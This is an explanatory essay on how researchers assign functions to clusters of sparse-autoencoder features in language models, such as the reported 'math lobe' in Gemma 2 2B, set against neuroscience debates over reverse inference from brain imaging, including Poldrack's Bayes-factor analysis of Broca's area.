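# Reverse inference and parcellation in assigning functions to clusters of language model features

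## What does it mean to say that a cluster of features has a function?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Internally it consists only of numbers, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe in terms a person can follow. One popular method breaks the model's internal state down into "features", each of which tends to be active on one kind of content. A single model can yield tens of thousands of features, so some researchers sort them into groups. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped features that fire in the same passages. They called the large groups "lobes", a term from brain anatomy, and reported one that is active mainly on mathematics and code.

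Calling a group of features a "math lobe" can mean different things. It might mean only that the features tend to activate together when the text contains equations. It might also mean that this part of the model does the mathematics, much as textbooks give Broca's area a role in producing speech. Neuroscientists have argued for two decades over how to get from the first kind of claim to the second.

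### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The list passes through the network's layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream; *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a highway that every layer reads from and writes to. Each token has its own stream, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads bring in information from the streams of earlier tokens. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process each token's stream separately.

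*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a sum. If h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are what the attention heads and the MLP contribute there, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. All the numbers computed along the way are called activations.

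*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that because the final state is a sum, researchers can split the computation into the contributions of individual components, at least if they ignore the rescaling that models apply between layers. They can then remove one contribution, or replace it with another, and run the rest of the model.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron, which is one number inside an MLP, often has no single clear meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into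 more than 4,000 features.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It takes one activation vector x from a chosen layer and processes it in two steps:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds b, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The output, f, is a list of coefficients much longer than x. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Shu and colleagues cite autoencoders with 32,000 and 128,000 coefficients, 8 and 32 times the length of x. The decoder then rebuilds x from the columns of the matrix D, each of which is a direction. It multiplies each column by its coefficient, sums the results, and adds a constant c to get x′.

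Training adjusts E, D, b and c to keep this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The right-hand term adds up the coefficients to penalize every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some autoencoders count the active features instead of adding up their coefficients. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, aiming for 80 or 160 active features at a time out of a dictionary of 16,000 or 65,000.

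A feature is one column of D, and it fires when its coefficient is above zero or some small threshold. The Alignment Forum post *tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small lm* gives an example from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. At the last token of the text "Let u be f(8). Let w", the activations are roughly 4 times a feature for the letter w plus 7 times a feature for "Let" followed by a variable name. Nearly all the other coefficients are zero.

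This procedure's assumptions and its loss both matter for later claims about function. According to Li and colleagues, it assumes that features are single directions, that the network combines them by addition, and that only a few are active at once. The loss has no term for what the model does next, so the autoencoder can learn a feature that helps rebuild x even if no later layer uses it. Shu and colleagues describe work in which features matched linguistic structure such as parts of speech, yet altering them often left the model's predictions unchanged. To address this, some newer autoencoders add a loss term for the effect on the model's output.

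### How features get their names

Features come out of training as numbered columns. The most common way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature's coefficient is highest, and write down what they have in common. A second language model often reads the passages and writes the description. Another approach is to look at the model's outputs and find which tokens the feature's direction makes more likely.

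A feature's inputs and outputs can give different impressions of it. In Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, one feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B model has the label "LaTeX markup for mathematical expressions", written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. LaTeX is the typesetting language in which most mathematicians write their papers. The tokens that the feature promotes most strongly are a plus sign, a comma and a blank space, followed by assorted dashes and fragments. It would be hard to infer the label from that list. Shu and colleagues cite recent work in which output-based names accounted better for what a model writes. This is to be expected, since a name taken from top-scoring passages summarises only the inputs.

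Top-scoring passages can also make a feature look more coherent than it is, because they come from the extreme end of its range. The Pythia post guards against this by sampling passages at every level of activation. When researchers name a whole cluster after the documents on which its features fire, that name, like a single feature's, summarizes inputs.

### The comparison with brain imaging

Most pictures of the "active" brain come from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. The scanner records the signal in small cubes of tissue while a volunteer does a task. Experimenters then compare two tasks, such as solving sums and reading the same numbers aloud, and look for places where the signal differs. They group these places into regions, usually using an existing map of the brain, and attribute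 to each region whatever process distinguishes the two tasks.

In forward inference, the experimenter knows the task and observes the activity. Reverse inference starts with activity in a region, from which the experimenter infers the process that must be under way. Neuroimaging and language model interpretability both depend on dividing a system into regions and interpreting the activity in them.

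### Three ways to intervene

Interpretability researchers have one large advantage over brain imagers. They can change any activation they like and run the same text again.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over other texts, to see what the model then does worse. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, such as from "7 + 5" into "3 + 4", to see whether the answer changes to match the first run. Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream, usually at high strength, to see whether the predicted behaviour appears. All three can disrupt a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the part's supposed function, so their results are hard to interpret without comparisons.

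### Six claims about a math lobe

With these tools in hand, it is possible to separate the things that somebody who speaks of a "math lobe" might be asserting:

1. Its features fire together, in the same stretches of text, more often than chance would produce.
2. They fire mostly on mathematical text.
3. An observer who sees only these features can tell whether the topic is mathematics.
4. Disabling them harms the model's mathematics.
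5. Disabling them harms its mathematics and little else.
6. They carry out a stated operation, such as adding two whole numbers.

Recording activations is enough to show that features fire together, that they fire more on mathematical text, and that the topic can be decoded from them. Many careful studies claim nothing further. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), for example, reports a feature that fires on tokens such as "matrix", "rows" and "theta", but explicitly makes no claim that the feature is causally responsible for reasoning.

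Their caution is sensible, because decoding information from part of a system is weak evidence that the system uses that part to process the information. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, describe what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, because whatever a person recognises by sight has first passed through the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects.

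Showing that disabling the lobe harms mathematics requires an ablation experiment. Even a clear drop in mathematical performance would not show that the lobe is specific to mathematics, since removing a model's embeddings would also ruin its algebra, along with its French and everything else. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues more generally that damage after removal reveals neither what information a component carries nor why the model needs it. The claim of harm to "mathematics and little else" therefore requires tests on other abilities. It also requires ablating other sets of features of similar size and activity, to check whether any comparable loss would have the same effect.

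Saying that a cluster performs a stated operation is another kind of claim, and "doing mathematics" is too vague to qualify. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register to explain a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr between what a system computes (addition), the procedure it uses (add the lowest digits, carry, move left), and the hardware it runs on (gears or silicon). A map of where activity occurs describes the hardware. A functional claim has to specify at least what the part computes, in enough detail that an experiment could prove it wrong.

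*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) gives an example of what this takes. The researchers gave three small Llama models the same sums as symbols, Python code and word problems, and identified the MLP neurons that mattered most in all three formats. They selected these neurons by intervening on them, without regard to how often they fired. Ablating the shared neurons quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while ablating an equal number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers also did the reverse, keeping the shared neurons and ablating the rest of the later MLPs. For addition and subtraction, keeping some 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to bring the model close to its normal performance.

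They then took cases where the model solved a sum in one format and failed it in another, and patched the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Patching about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while patching random neurons repaired almost none. Finally, they sorted the neurons by what they respond to, using simple rules such as "the result lies in this range" or "the result leaves this remainder". On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell under exactly the same rules in all three formats, although the overlap was far above chance.

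That is strong evidence for a claim of limited scope. The experiments left the attention heads and the earlier layers intact, and Naganna and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that such ablations spare many other abilities. There is no evidence of this kind for a cluster that someone has only observed activating.

Others have drawn up similar lists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) has six levels of claim about features, from being statistically present in the activations to an account that predicts the results of new interventions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) summarises the warning as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". The claims in these lists become more ambitious, but they do not always imply one another. Features that never fire together could each be necessary for the model to do mathematics. Successfully steering a model by changing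 one part also does not show that the model normally relies on that part, because other pathways may lead to the same behaviour (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026).

### The LaTeX example

A feature in the Pythia post shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false. The feature fires on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX. It responds more strongly when mathematical words precede the sign, and much more weakly when the word "sold", which suggests money, comes before it. The usual method of naming would make this a mathematics feature, and a strong response from it is fairly good evidence that a formula is coming.

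When the author ablated the feature, only predictions for LaTeX-related tokens appeared to change. This is partly because ablation subtracts the feature's direction multiplied by its coefficient, so it subtracts nothing where the coefficient is zero. If the feature is inactive throughout "What is seven times eight?", removing it cannot change the answer.

Suppose that a lobe consisted of several hundred features like this one, for dollar signs, backslashes, curly brackets and the commands for fractions and Greek letters. They would fire together, because documents that contain one of these contain the others. They would fire mostly on mathematical text, so they would be excellent predictors of the topic. Disabling them could leave the model as good at multiplying seven by eight as before. It might still seem to harm the model's mathematics if the test was how well the model predicts the next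 token of a mathematics paper, because so many of those tokens are markup.

This lobe is invented, but researchers have found the same pattern in features that were thought to represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text, and repeated this across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into the web text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, and between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination. For 248 of the features that did not respond, they had another model write counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activates the feature and paraphrased reasoning that doesn't. None of the 248 passed this second test. Amplifying three of the original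 features in Gemma 3 12B lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

Ma and colleagues tested features one at a time, and they leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread across many features, none of which would track it alone. That possibility is probably the best reason to study clusters.

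## What did the study that reported a math lobe measure?

Li and colleagues reported the math lobe in a paper they posted in October 2024 and published in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025. They studied the directions of a model's features at three scales, which they called "atom", "brain" and "galaxy". The math lobe appears in the middle part, on the brain scale, where they asked whether features with similar functions also point in similar directions, much as neurons with similar functions often sit close together in a brain.

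The study used co-occurrence to judge which features have similar functions, calling features "functionally similar" if they tend to fire together within a document. A "functional lobe" is therefore a group of co-firing features by definition, and calling it "functional" adds no evidence about what the group does.

### Counting which features fire together

The model was Gemma 2 2B, and the autoencoder came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. Its input is the residual stream at layer 12, about halfway through the network. The autoencoder has roughly 16,000 features, and an average of 41 are active at each token.

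Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model. The documents came from the Pile, a large collection of text and code drawn from 22 smaller sources for training language models. The researchers took one stretch of at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut it into blocks of 256, which makes at most 200,000 blocks in all. A feature counted as firing if its coefficient was above 1. Two features co-occurred if both fired somewhere in the same block.

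A feature that fires once, weakly, in a block counts the same as one that fires strongly on every other word. A block of 256 tokens is about 200 words of English, so two features can count as co-occurring even if one fires in the first sentence and the other in the last. Li and colleagues chose this length to find features that occur together within a document, and they describe the block as a coarse "time resolution". But features can co-occur in this sense without either one influencing the other, and without any later layer combining them.

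### The phi coefficient

Raw co-occurrence counts would be misleading, because a feature that fires almost everywhere co-occurs with almost every other feature. Li and colleagues tried five scores that correct for this in different ways. They used the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables, to find the lobes they display and name.

For a given pair of features, let a be the number of blocks in which both fire, b the number in which only the first fires, c the number in which only the second fires, and d the number in which neither does. Then

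φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Phi is 1 if the two features always fire in the same blocks, 0 if they fire independently, and negative if they fire in the same blocks less often than they would by chance.

Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they were independent, they would fire together in about 10 blocks, but suppose they fire together in 60. Then a = 60, b = c = 40 and d = 860. The numerator is 60 × 860 − 40 × 40 = 50,000, the denominator is 100 × 900 = 90,000, and phi is 0.56.

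For the same pair, the simple matching coefficient is 0.92. This is the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does, and it would still be 0.80 if the two features never fired together. The overlap coefficient divides the number of blocks in which both features fire by the number in which the rarer one fires. If one feature fires in only 10 blocks, all of them among the 500 where a common feature fires, the overlap coefficient is 1 while phi is only 0.10. The Jaccard and Dice scores, 0.43 and 0.60 for the original pair, leave out the blocks in which neither feature fires.

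With 16,000 features there are more than 130 million pairs to score. Li and colleagues applied a standard algorithm called spectral clustering to the resulting table. It treats the features as a network in which a higher score means a stronger link, and searches for a division into groups that cuts mostly weak links. The algorithm puts every feature into exactly one group. The researchers set the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm returns that number whether or not the features naturally form that many groups.

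### How the lobes got their names

At this stage the lobes were only lists of feature numbers. To find out what each one "specializes in", Li and colleagues ran 10,000 Pile documents through the model, again in blocks of 256 tokens. For each block they calculated the share of each lobe's features that fired and credited the block to the lobe with the highest share. Each Pile document is labeled with its source, so they could count how often each lobe had the highest share in each kind of document.

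When the researchers requested two lobes, the features split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they requested three, the code and math lobe stayed mostly intact and the English lobe split in two. One of the new lobes was the most active lobe more often on short texts and dialogue, such as chat-room messages and parliamentary proceedings, and the other more often on scientific papers.

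Mathematics shared a lobe with code in both partitions, so "math lobe" is an abbreviation. All five scores produced a code and math lobe, so it is probably not a quirk of phi, though all five used the same autoencoder and text. The lobe could reflect a kind of reasoning that code and mathematics share, or it could reflect their shared use of brackets, operators, numerals and single-letter names. The hypothetical lobe of LaTeX features, for dollar signs, backslashes and Greek letters, would also have ranked first on the mathematical documents.

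The winner-takes-all count also hides the margin of each win. If 600 of one lobe's 6,000 features fire in a block, and 440 of another lobe's 4,000, the second lobe wins by 11% to 10%, although fewer of its features fired. It would also have won if none of the first lobe's features had fired. A chart of wins therefore can't show whether the English lobes' features stop firing during mathematics or keep firing at nearly the same rate.

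The labels are also coarse because they describe a document's source, so a paragraph of plain English from a mathematical source counts as mathematics. Li and colleagues built the lobes from features that fire together in Pile documents, so we would expect the lobes to differ by type of document. Naming the lobes identifies the difference that the clustering found, but doesn't independently check that the clusters are functional units.

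### Do co-firing features point the same way?

The study's most striking statistics concern geometry. Each feature has a direction, which is its column in the decoder. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Li and colleagues made the lobes without using these directions, so they could then check whether the features in a lobe point in similar directions.

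They tested this in two ways. In one, they clustered the features again using only cosine similarity and compared the new groups with the co-occurrence lobes. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. To estimate chance agreement, they shuffled the labels of the cosine groups many times. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations from the shuffled results, which rejects the hypothesis that the two groupings are unrelated.

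In the other test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its direction alone. They trained it on 80% of the features and tested it on the remaining 20%. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each lobe, so that always predicting the largest lobe would not score well. They then replaced all the directions with random ones and trained again. The classifier scored 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions, which rejects the hypothesis that a feature's direction carries no information about its lobe.

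Co-firing and direction are related, but only loosely. A figure like 954 standard deviations measures how surprising a result would be under chance and indicates little about the size of the effect. With 16,000 features, shuffled labels hardly ever show more than a tiny agreement, so even a modest real agreement is hundreds of standard deviations above chance. In the 2024 version of the paper by Li and colleagues, the axis for the mutual information scores runs from 0 to only 0.06, and the axis for the classifier runs from 0.5 to 0.8. For two lobes of equal size, a mutual information score of 0.06 would mean that about 64 of every 100 features fall on matching sides, compared with 50 by chance.

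Li and colleagues also preferred phi to the other four scores because its lobes matched the geometry best. That selection can't explain results this far from chance, but it means the lobes they show are the most compact of those they tried.

Neither test measures function in the sense of work that the model depends on. Both compare which features at layer 12 fire together with which way those features point. In a network like Gemma, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If one deleted every layer after layer 12 from the trained model and repeated the study, the co-occurrence counts, the lobes, their names, the 954 and the 74 would all be the same, even though the model could no longer add two numbers or finish a sentence.

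### Why a shared topic is enough

Document topics could explain the lobes without any division of labour inside the model. If many features respond to things that appear in mathematical documents, they will fire in the same blocks of text, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

Two features can have a phi coefficient well above zero even if they fire independently of each other within mathematical text. Take 1,000 blocks again, and suppose that 200 are mathematical. Each feature fires in a random half of the mathematical blocks and nowhere else, so it fires in 100 blocks, as before. Both fire in a quarter of the mathematical blocks, which is 50 blocks, and phi is 0.44.

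| Number of blocks in which | Original pair | Pair with only a topic in common | Same topic pair, mathematical blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| both fire | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| only the first fires | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| only the second fires | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| neither fires | 860 | 850 | 50 |
| **Phi** | **0.56** | **0.44** | **0** |

Most of the original pair's correlation could therefore come from the topic. The coin-tossing features are unrelated inside the mathematical blocks, where their phi is zero, but they appear closely related across the whole corpus. A feature that fires in 100 of the non-mathematical blocks would have a phi of −0.11 with either of them. An algorithm that keeps strong links and cuts weak ones would group the two mathematical features and leave out the third.

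The example generalizes. If a topic takes up a share t of the blocks, and each feature fires independently in a share q of the blocks on that topic and nowhere else, then

φ = q(1 − t) / (1 − tq)

For a rare topic, t is close to zero, so phi is close to q. Two unrelated features that each fire in 80% of the blocks on a rare topic would have a phi of nearly 0.8.

Part of what real features track does seem to belong to the document as a whole and to outlast the sentence. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used the same model, layer and corpus as Li and colleagues but trained their own autoencoders. They measured how long the residual stream stays aligned with a feature's direction after the feature has fired. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control text made by joining sentences from different documents.

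A co-occurrence map also reproduces any finer division of the text by subject. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features that fire in the same sentences of a biology textbook. The chapters on inheritance, biotechnology, the endocrine system and the respiratory system each occupy a compact region of the resulting map. The map is useful for navigating a model's features, but these regions are more naturally explained by textbook chapters keeping to their subject than by the model having a dedicated part for endocrinology.

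There is also a theoretical argument that sparse autoencoders should be expected to find topics. A topic model is an older statistical tool that describes each document as a mixture of themes. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) defined a topic model for embeddings and showed that, under certain assumptions, fitting it amounts to minimizing the usual autoencoder loss. They conclude that features are better seen as thematic components than as controls for steering a model. When they cluster features into larger groups, they call the groups topics.

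That argument is limited because it assumes, among other things, that the strengths of different topics are independent once the document's mixture is known. It also starts from embeddings of whole documents, whereas Li and colleagues used an autoencoder that works token by token. Even if a loss function fits a topic model, some of the resulting features could matter to the model's output. Still, given the argument, it is unsurprising that groups of features line up with kinds of text.

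### The geometry could come from the topics too

The geometry could still seem to reflect something deeper than co-occurrence, because it isn't obvious why features that merely share a topic would point in similar directions.

For *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took passages of Wikipedia text and recorded only which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. They then trained a small autoencoder solely to compress that list into a few hundred numbers and recover it. With only 200 numbers, the autoencoder gave related words similar directions, and clusters formed for verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 numbers the clusters weakened, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

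The clusters form because overlap between directions can help when words occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" point in similar directions, the word "December" also raises the network's output for "Christmas", which usually helps in real text. A network with limited capacity can use such correlations to save space. The clusters come from the statistics of the text, in a network that only stores and retrieves words.

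Geometry can also arise because a network computes with it. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as whether Seattle lies north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no co-occurrence patterns to copy, yet its internal representation contained a map. The intact network was 98% accurate. Accuracy fell to 93% when everything except the map coordinates was blanked out, and to 22% when the coordinates were removed. This ablation, more than the map's shape, showed that the network used the map.

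Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the structure matches which features fire together. By that test, the lobes look like a product of text statistics, because Li and colleagues used co-firing to find them. But the test comes from toy networks, and Prieto and colleagues leave applying it to more realistic settings for future research. In a language model, features that share a topic could also be part of the same computation. If some part of Gemma did do the mathematics, its features would presumably fire together in mathematical text and form much the same lobe.

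An easy further check would be to compute phi using only the mathematical blocks. Features that still clustered would have more in common than the broad topic of mathematics, although a narrower topic, such as algebra or geometry, might still explain the clustering.

### What the result supports, and what others have found since

Li and colleagues' data support one of the six claims about a math lobe, that its features fire together. The data also support the claim that these features fire mostly on mathematical text, if the claim is widened to include code and "mostly" means "more than the other lobes do". Their charts show which lobe tends to be most active for a given kind of document. Other figures are needed to answer the reverse question of how reliably an active lobe indicates the topic or the process under way.

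Li and colleagues made no intervention, such as ablating or amplifying a lobe, and did not measure how well the model does mathematics, so the claims about harm and about a stated operation remain untested. They did not claim otherwise, and in the journal version they add that their "playful analogies are not meant to be precise".

Li and colleagues write that they have not explained why the structure forms. The summary of their paper on their institute's website makes a stronger claim, presenting the lobes as a sign that language models develop functional specialization during training. But it lists as an open question whether the lobes correspond to modules that researchers could manipulate independently.

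No one seems to have published a direct replication of the lobes. The nearest comparison is a post on the forum LessWrong by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who also studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with the older GPT-2 Small. They counted two features as co-occurring only if both fired on the same token, and compared the counts with those expected if features fired independently. Some pairs co-occurred more often than expected, and many less often.

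The clusters they describe are much smaller than a lobe. One in Gemma fires on the word "of" and distinguishes phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". Another, in GPT-2 Small, tracks the position of a character within a web address. The clusters are small partly because the method discarded weak links until none had more than 200 features. Even so, the contrast suggests that the 256-token block contributes a lot to the lobes, since features can fire in the same block just because they relate to the same subject, while those that fire on the same token can be specific to a phrase.

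Clarke and colleagues also found co-occurrence that had nothing to do with meaning. In Gemma, many features fired together on the special marker at the start of a text, strongly enough to distort the clustering until the researchers excluded the marker.

A more recent project, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), groups neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. It then tests on new prompts whether each group is necessary and sufficient for the model's output, a step that Li and colleagues left out.

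## Why do neuroscientists distrust inferring a mental process from brain activity?

Someone who concludes that a model is doing mathematics because its math lobe is active has made a reverse inference. By 2006 brain imagers were making such inferences so often that Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote of an "epidemic" and included his own papers in it.

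Usually the inference is informal. Researchers scan people during a task, find activity in a region they didn't expect, and explain it by citing other studies that found activity in the same place. Sometimes the main result depends on this inference. Poldrack gives two examples involving the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that many studies have linked to reward. In one experiment, people playing an economic game showed activity there when they punished players who had cheated, and the experimenters inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In the other, the striatum of rats was more active while they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the experimenters concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

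### The argument in three steps

Poldrack breaks the reasoning down like this:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active while mental process X was supposedly under way.
3. So process X was under way during task A.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. At best, the other studies establish that if X is under way, then Z is active, but the conclusion depends on the reverse, that if Z is active, then X is under way. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if area Z were active when, and only when, process X was under way, but few regions are likely to be that exclusive. The word "supposedly" is needed because nobody observes a mental process directly. The earlier experimenters inferred it from the task they had set.

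Although reverse inference affirms the consequent, Poldrack didn't think it was worthless. A doctor who diagnoses strep throat from a fever and white spots on the tonsils makes the same kind of inference, and is often right. The value of such an inference depends on how much the evidence raises the probability of the conclusion.

### Bayes' theorem

Write X for "the process is under way" and Z for "the region is active". Bayes' theorem then gives

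P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X | Z) is the posterior, the probability of the process given the activity. P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process in this task before anyone looks at the scan. P(Z | X), which forward inference estimates, is how often the region is active when the process is under way. P(Z | not X) is how often the region is active when the process is absent.

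Poldrack illustrates Bayes' theorem with the weather. If it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30% of days, and it never rains without clouds, then seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 20% to 0.2 / 0.3, or 67%.

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. In this form,

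posterior odds = prior odds × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The ratio on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures the region's selectivity. P(Z | X) alone isn't enough to determine it. Tal Yarkoni gives an example from the prefrontal cortex in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015). Suppose difficult working-memory tasks activate a region 80% of the time, and tasks involving recognition memory, emotion and pain also activate it about 80% of the time. The Bayes factor is then close to 1, so activity in the region is hardly evidence of working memory.

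Poldrack cites a convention that treats a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 as weak evidence, between 3 and 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong.

### Broca's area and language

Poldrack put numbers on one of the best-known pairings of a brain region with a function, Broca's area and language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He defined the region as a cube 20 mm wide, centered on a point in the left frontal lobe where an earlier study had found activity for both the sounds and the meanings of words. He counted the comparisons that reported activity inside the cube.

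| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| **Share active** | **19.1%** | **8.5%** |

The Bayes factor is 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3, which is weak evidence by the convention. If the probability of language was 0.5 before the scan, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior odds are 2.3, which is a probability of 0.69.

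A prior of 0.5 is also too high for many reverse inferences. Poldrack notes that researchers tend to use the method when their task wasn't designed to involve the process, so the prior should be fairly low. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability of language only to 0.20. If we take the prior from the database, where 27% of the comparisons concern language, the posterior is 45%, because only 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated this part of Broca's area concerned language.

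An inactive region is even less informative in this case. Four out of five language comparisons reported no activity in the cube, so finding no activity there lowers the odds that a comparison involved language by only 12%.

These figures describe published experiments under the database's broad label of "language", and Poldrack warns that such coarse categories probably don't match the mind's actual processes very well. They also depend on the size of the region. Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes around the same point:

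| Width of the cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 |

(The posterior for the 20 mm cube is 0.69 without rounding the Bayes factor first.) The largest cube has a thousand times the volume of the smallest, so it includes activity from much neighbouring tissue that may be doing something else. In a standard brain atlas, the area that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube. Poldrack concludes that many common reverse inferences probably rest on regions too large to be selective.

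Researchers can look for more selective activity by choosing smaller regions or by looking at several regions together. They can also raise the prior with other evidence. Poldrack's example is a study by Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas engage people's emotions more than others. They also timed the answers. In dilemmas such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to approve of the act than to reject it, while in less personal dilemmas they took longer to reject it. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, it supports the same conclusion as the scans.

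### Is the anterior cingulate "selective for pain"?

The best-known dispute about reverse inference concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue near the midline of the brain. It is active in so many kinds of experiments that researchers have proposed a long list of functions for it. Shackman, Salomons and colleagues (2011), in *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control*, found that negative emotion, pain and cognitive control activate overlapping parts of it.

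Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that this variety was an illusion produced by forward inference. They used Neurosynth, a tool that Yarkoni built with Poldrack and others. It automatically extracts words and brain coordinates from published papers. For any word and any point in the brain, it compares how often studies that use the word report activity there with how often other studies do. In 2015 it covered 10,903 studies.

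Lieberman and Eisenberger began with 21 terms for pain, executive control (planning and directing one's own thinking), conflict between competing responses, and salience (how much something stands out). In the forward direction, every term was associated with at least some activity in the region. In the reverse direction, the three pain terms covered most of the region and the others almost none. They then looked at eight evenly spaced points along the region. "Pain" passed their significance threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points.

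They based these comparisons on z-scores, which count standard deviations from chance, as the figure of 954 for the geometry of the lobes does. Yarkoni objected that a z-score measures how strong the evidence for an association is, not how strong the association itself is. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can give a more significant result than a trial of talking therapy with 100, even if the therapy works better.

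In Poldrack's data on Broca's area, the gap between 19.1% and 8.5% is about 8.5 standard errors, which practically rules out chance, but the Bayes factor is only 2.3. With four times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the gap would be 17 standard errors and the Bayes factor would still be 2.3. A well-studied topic such as pain can therefore get a high z-score from a modest association.

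### The base rate of pain

Neurosynth can also give posterior probabilities, but it calculates them using a prior of 50% for every word. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledged this and warned that a posterior of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance that the study was about pain. In a further reply, *Still not selective*, Yarkoni worked out how much difference the prior makes. The word "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth, while "memory" occurs in 16% and "motor" in 18%.

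At a point in the region where activity raises the probability of "pain" from a prior of 50% to 82%, the Bayes factor is 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6. With a prior of 3.5%, the same activity raises the odds from 0.036 to 0.165, a probability of 14%. Most of the region provides weaker evidence, and according to Yarkoni the probability of "pain" there is no higher than 10%. "Motor" would be a better guess than "pain" even if the activity had no bearing on movement, because its probability would stay at its prior of 18%.

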